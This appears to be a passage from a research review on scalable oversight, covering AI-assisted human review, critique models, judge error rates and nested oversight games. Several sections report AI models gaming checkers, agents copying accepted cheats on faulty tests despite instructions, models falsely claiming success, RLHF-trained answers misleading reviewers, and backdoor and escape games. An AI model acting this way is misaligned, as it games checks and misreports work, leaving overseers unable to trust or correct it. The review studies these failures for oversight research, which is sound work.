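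Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The 192 participants got 55% right before using GPT-3.5. Those who then questioned it freely reached 69%, significantly below the 75% the model scored alone. A second group first read the model's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

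Some participants caught the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, a participant chose the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the participant the right answer. Looking for contradictions may not work on a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

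### Critique models and automated code review

A critique model gives the reviewer specific faults to check, and checking them can be easier than searching a whole answer for errors. It can also point the reviewer to faults that don't exist.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT partly on bugs that contractors had planted in ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Because the raters knew of at least one real bug in the code, they could judge a critique by whether it caught that bug, not only by how convincing it sounded.

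In tests, contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Those using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did by itself, and improved on it mainly by leaving out bugs it had invented.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first human rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique and found a serious fault in 24% of these cases. A second rater without critiques found comparable faults in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted mistaken criticisms.

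A reviewer can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that tests of oversight should therefore check whether the reviewer found the actual error as well as whether the verdict was right. They built five datasets for this purpose, most with expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution.

Newer code reviewers still have to trade missed faults against false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduced a reviewer of that name and compared it with two general coding agents:

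| Reviewer | Comments that matched a known fault | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |

The reviewers that found the most faults also made the most unhelpful comments. More than nine in ten of their comments matched nothing on the list of known faults, though some may have described real faults that the list left out. Every reviewer missed at least 70% of the known faults, so a review without comments was weak evidence that the code was sound.

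More information can reduce both kinds of error. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. CriticGPT had worked on short snippets and could not read a whole codebase or run code.

OpenAI now runs its reviewer on every proposed change to its internal code. In a 2025 talk, Trębacz said that people were starting to treat a clean review as a sign that code was safe to deploy, which can lead to errors of omission. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, so most of them get no warning. The company has seen fewer accepted changes that later need bug fixes, although this measure doesn't count undiscovered bugs.

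Checking the comments can be hard even for the person who wrote the code. Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

A review can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the share of tasks that passed their tests fell from 91.4% to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's code. The share rose from 71.6% to 89.7% when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's code. The study involved only AI reviewers, but teams of people and AI have a similar problem when the weaker member makes the final decision.

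### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

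Much depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). One of the included studies shows both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

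Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for scalable oversight when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. Reviewing an answer is also usually a decision, and combinations of people and AI lost performance on decisions (*g* = −0.27). On creative work, they showed a small gain that was not statistically significant.

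Most of those experiments used older AI systems. Recchia and colleagues note that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. However, an update covering only generative AI found the same pattern as the original. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

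AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family checked more. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The numbers therefore depend partly on the kind of checking they are meant to help evaluate.

Some results are better than the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and the skill of working with it seemed to include checking for errors and relying on it selectively. People may also need to learn when a particular system fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants whether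 their decisions had been right, which reviewers outside a laboratory often never learn.

### Recording a judgement first

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This gives them a view to defend and leaves a record of how far the AI moved them. It can also keep several reviewers' judgements independent. In a very small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

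*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that such interventions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce it among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Reviewers may also become more sceptical of the AI without getting better at telling when it is wrong, as happened in earlier studies described in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026).

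Every participant in Recchia and colleagues' main trial recorded a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The trial had no comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether the step helped. Recording a judgement first probably helps little when that judgement is close to a guess, because the reviewer has no good reason to keep it.

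### Showing arguments for both answers

Showing reviewers arguments for both answers could counter confirmation bias by making them consider the alternative. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, participants who read both arguments were more accurate than the others on questions the model had answered wrongly. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. The benefit on wrong answers needs confirmation because it came from an exploratory analysis and each participant saw only one such question.

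Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found no benefit from a similar display. In their study at Google DeepMind, people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Raters who saw two such write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts did no better than raters without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. The raters who saw the two write-ups may have ignored them.

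### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. That one showed raters the search results and quoted evidence but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the fact-checker was right, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters with this help still did about as well as raters without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

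Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to as much as 86% when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Other studies also suggest that the content of an explanation matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more AI answers when given AI explanations than when given only the source document, and fewer when shown the relevant passages. With passages, they tended to reject answers too readily, and neither aid improved accuracy on lists and summaries. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice. Such explanations could still mislead people if the AI chose the extracts selectively.

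*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Recchia and colleagues' trial met this condition poorly, because checking a claim about surgery or contract law could require much of the knowledge needed to answer the question. Checking is much easier when a quotation settles a simple factual claim.

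### Dividing the work

Human reviewers can check only the answers in which the AI has less confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the results agreed. They accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the rest. Agreement was a fairly reliable guide to accuracy here, though Ding found it a poor one on science questions.

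| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People improved the result because they were more accurate than the AI on the sentences they received (71.3% compared with 60.5%), even though they were less accurate overall. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the method also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs. It can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently, because people never see those sentences.

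Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, divided the work by stage instead. They compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for social science research. In one, AI agents ran the whole project. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of the 100 fully automated projects and 16 of the 100 others. A smaller experiment suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each contributed to the improvement. Even with both, 35% of the projects lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect.

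The best division of work can also change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their study with a more practised pool of raters, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw the evidence took part later than those who didn't.

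## Checking systems that are stronger or trained to pass

A checker's error rate depends on the outputs used to measure it, so the rate can change even when the checker stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. One of these checkers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, though nobody had trained the models against it. Training a model against a checker can also raise the checker's error rate.

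### How training selects for undetected errors

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Errors the checker catches score low and become rarer, while errors it misses score as well as right answers and persist. With repeated training, the remaining errors are increasingly the kinds the checker misses, whether or not the model intends this.

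In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, 270 contain obvious errors and 30 contain hidden errors. The checker accepts 80% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. After each round of training, the model's next 1,000 answers contain the three kinds in the same proportions as the accepted answers did.

| Invented example | Right | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Accepted by the checker | False acceptance rate |
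|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 270 | 30 | 614 | 18% |
| After 1 round | 912 | 44 | 44 | 774 | 50% |
| After 2 rounds | 943 | 6 | 51 | 801 | 82% |
| After 20 rounds | 689 | 0 | 311 | 831 | 90% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obvious errors. But the checker accepts hidden errors slightly more often than right answers, so hidden errors become more common. After 20 rounds, the model is a little less accurate than at the start, while the checker approves far more of its answers. If the checker had missed a random 18% of wrong answers, training would not have favored any kind of error over another. The false acceptance rate would have stayed at 18%, and right answers would have come to dominate.

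The 30 hidden errors at the start also matter because training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026). So a list of a judge's weaknesses doesn't show which ones a model will learn to exploit.

Experiments show the same contrast between random and exploitable errors. For random errors, theory predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to *J* = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false alarm rate). In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2. The model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the reversals. However, a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, researchers planted a flaw that made the checker reward wrong answers containing a particular word. The model's accuracy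 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training against ordinary AI judges with no planted flaws. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, and an AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models that played no part in the training re-marked the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three stronger models rejected.

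With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger models may also have blind spots, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

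The criteria were another weakness. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, the three re-marking models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of medical prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the marks in the criteria were for including something, and less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. A better judge can't fix this, because it applies the same criteria.

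If the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores for the same answers fall, this is a sign that training is selecting for answers that exploit the training judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias in either judge cannot produce this pattern. But the stronger judge can also fail. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled a separate judge used only for evaluation.

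### Training on human approval

Models can learn during training to exploit human checkers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to get high scores from a reward model based on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories, using two alternative reward models, and another to write programs. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

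Reviewers then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
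| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The trained model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the reviewers wrote. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

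Researchers often cited the study as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

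Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the story information, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human reviewers. They found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

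Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many training systems shorten inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates reviewers who don't have time to read it. The second point is partly persuasive, since scalable oversight is meant for reviewers who can't check everything, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should not see the story. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and better evidence that an uninformed checker is dangerous when the model can't find the right answers. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models able to tamper with their checker do so most readily when honest work seldom earns a reward.

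### What happens after one cheat is accepted

A false acceptance can lead to more bad work even without training, if other AI agents see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments, an automatic check labelled any code that passed the visible tests "accepted".

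When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents whose record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

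Rejecting a cheat did not always deter agents that saw it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate of 0.6%. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. Agents may have taken the record as permission, but it also showed them a method that worked. Both explanations fit, because agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected".

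Correcting the mistake afterwards only partly worked. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before any acceptance. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

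The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% compared with 32%). Vaid also planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where agents saw their neighbours' code without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but none of them cheated on the next problem.

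Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after a cheat was accepted, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such a chain begins in practice.

These experiments undermine the usual assumption in error calculations that each decision is separate from the rest. If accepting one cheat raises the share of cheating submissions from 4% to 94%, even a checker whose false acceptance rate stays constant will then accept more than twenty times as many cheats.

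### Overseeing a stronger system

To estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*,

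probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. In each game, every model had one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. The researchers fitted lines showing how these ratings rose with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

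In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden mafia member, who eliminates them one by one. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious function in a working program and the guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

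| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only 73% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. More steps helped as the gap widened in the three games where guards gain more from general ability.

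The 51.7% for Debate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Debate is therefore less safe than it looks beside the other games. The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code is also doubtful, because it must depend heavily on how the researchers extended the fitted lines. In the games that the models played, even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them better.

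The opponents were following instructions to play a part and hadn't been trained against the guards. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although an error in one could make the next more likely to fail. The percentages are best read as illustrations of the method. The more useful finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, so a success rate from one kind of oversight doesn't apply to another.

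### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

Some AI developers plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

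Their argument distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Safety research depends on these hard tasks. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and must judge how much they can learn from these about the real system.

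An agent that learns from flawed human judgement will repeat the flaws in that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why its errors may also be harder to find than those in human research. Training an agent to win reviewers' approval leaves the errors that they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make and so may not look for. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future safety arguments might also rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

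Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a hidden weakness. In another invented example, a new system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten studies each report a result that a safe system would always produce and an unsafe one would produce half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, an unsafe system would produce all ten results anyway. The chance then falls only to about 9%, so anyone who overlooks the shared assumption will understate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

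Scientists usually correct such mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues say that safety researchers can't count on this, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Parts of this argument have experimental support. Mahmoud and colleagues observed the selection effect directly, and different models share many of their errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But those failures were easy to catch, and no experiment has yet shown that safety research by AI contains more undetected errors than comparable human research.

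### Whether checking is easier than producing

The most general reply is that checking work is usually easier than producing it, so a weaker checker can keep up with a stronger system. Factoring a very large number may take years, but anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them. The results from Backdoor Code also support this reply, since weak guards competed well against much stronger opponents.

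How widely this applies depends on whether a single test can catch every possible mistake. Multiplying a number's proposed factors together is such a test. No comparable test exists for a research report, where the reviewer has to find any wrong step or notice what is missing. The checker's advantage may also be too small. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge was much larger than the model it scored, but it was still wrong about at least 15% of the criteria it newly credited.

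Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does, could extend the advantage. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question for safety research. They add that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Developers can also use a more trustworthy checker from time to time, although no perfect checker exists for hard judgements about safety. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with planted flaws in which using a perfect checker on every tenth training step let models recover from milder flaws. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that triggered the flaw.

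### Computer-checked proofs

Checking works best on formal proofs. The author writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The author's style, confidence and reputation don't affect the result. Unless the kernel has a bug, a cleverer author can't get an invalid step accepted, and training a system to pass the check can't reward false proofs. A person can then rely on a proof of any length without reading it.

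Proof checking also works as a training signal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models proposed answers by majority vote and learned only from those that passed a Lean proof check. They did almost as well as models trained on the known answers, with average scores of 35.4 and 35.6 in one comparison.

But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. If a model writes the statement as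 well as the proof, the statement can be wrong even when the proof is valid. When one system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it confirmed were right.

Proofs therefore let people check a statement instead of a long argument, which is a much shorter task. This helps a lot in mathematics and in software whose requirements people can write down exactly. It helps little with the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody has a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to behave honestly after release. Developers could still use proofs to secure parts of the software around such a system, such as the code that limits which files it can open.

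## How to measure a checker's error rate

Where no proof checker applies, someone has to compare a checker's verdicts with ground truth and count the mistakes. Developers often instead measure how well the checker agrees with people or other models, which is easier.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

If 5% of decisions should fail, a checker that passes every decision still agrees with the truth 95% of the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that a checker that agrees with the truth in a share *r* of cases can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 1 − *r*. Ranking two systems reliably from its verdicts could therefore require their true scores to differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At 95% agreement that is 10 percentage points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

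High agreement with people can make an AI judge's false findings more likely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated researchers who compare two groups of outputs using a judge's raw scores. On rating scales, tests most often reported nonexistent differences when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends also reporting the direction of a judge's bias and how often its scores fall on the wrong side of a pass mark.

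The labels used for comparison may also be misleading. Studies often compare the AI judge with a pooled human label, such as the median of several ratings, but compare people with one another individually. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that pooling removes much of the random error in human ratings, which gives the judge an easier target. A fairer test also scores each person against the others' pooled ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that a model, after calibration against human scores, wrote 39 of the 54 "ground truth" labels in its code-quality tests, so most of the agreement it measured was between models.

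Agreement between models is no better as evidence, because models share many mistakes and can agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement between two judges does show that at least one is wrong, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*.

### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth is hardest to get where AI checking would be most useful, because experts who could settle every case quickly would have less need of a checker. In the Los Angeles debt cases, a reliable label took three independent readings of a file. On other tasks, no single expert knows enough to label a case reliably.

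Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a partial substitute for tasks that cross several specialisms. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to rule out heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option whether it is right. If the specialist rules it out, they check whether the AI avoided it. With *K* options, and *q* as the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided,

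accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

An AI that avoids the ruled-out option on 93.3% of four-option questions is therefore about 80% accurate. A label that only rules out one option carries less information than an ordinary label, so at that accuracy it takes 3.5 times as many to get the same precision. The method also needs a reliable specialist for every option, so it can't be used for most open-ended work.

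Without labels, it can be impossible to tell a bias from a sound preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length made a judge worse at picking the best summaries in one dataset, because people also rated the longer summaries higher.

### Correcting a raw flag rate

The share of decisions that a checker flags usually differs from the share that are wrong. Correcting the flagged share requires knowing the checker's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, which earlier sections called the catch rate. Specificity is the share of right decisions that it passes, or one minus the false-alarm rate.

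The flags consist of wrong decisions caught and right decisions flagged by mistake, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The checker in the first section's example had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it flagged 13.5% of decisions. So the true rate is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7, or 5%.

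The answer depends on getting both numbers right. The table keeps the flag rate at 13.5% and changes one of them at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 92% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 88% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 0% |

Being wrong about sensitivity by 10 points moves the estimate by less than a point, while being wrong about specificity by 2 points moves it by more than 2.5 points. This is because most decisions are right, so a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many flags.

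The problem is worse for rarer errors. Pinterest uses an AI judge to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. If the judge also caught 90% of violations, the share it flagged would be 90% higher than the true share.

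A small denominator in the formula also magnifies any error in the numerator. If a checker flags at random, the denominator is zero, and no correction can recover the true rate from its flags.

A checker's error rates measured on one system's answers may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers: the correction divides by a measure of how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, which was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When the error rates were measured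 separately for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose a checker catches 80 of 100 known errors. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points, so its sensitivity could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many known errors.

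A checker that catches every error in a test may still miss others. A checker that misses 1% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 errors is still consistent with a miss rate near 1%. A perfect score on 30 is consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of errors tested. This assumes that the errors are independent, so 300 variations of one bug are much weaker evidence.

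These margins carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose an auditor measures sensitivity on 100 wrong decisions and specificity on 100 right ones, then applies the formula to the 1,000 decisions in the example. The estimate is 5%, with a margin of about 9 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 14%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If people had instead judged a random 200 of the 1,000 decisions and ignored the checker, the margin would have been about 3 points.

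Correction is therefore not always the best use of human labels. Lee and colleagues found that correction works best when the judge is accurate and about half the answers are right. On a set of chatbot comparisons, human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any of the seven AI judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that correcting its judgments gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

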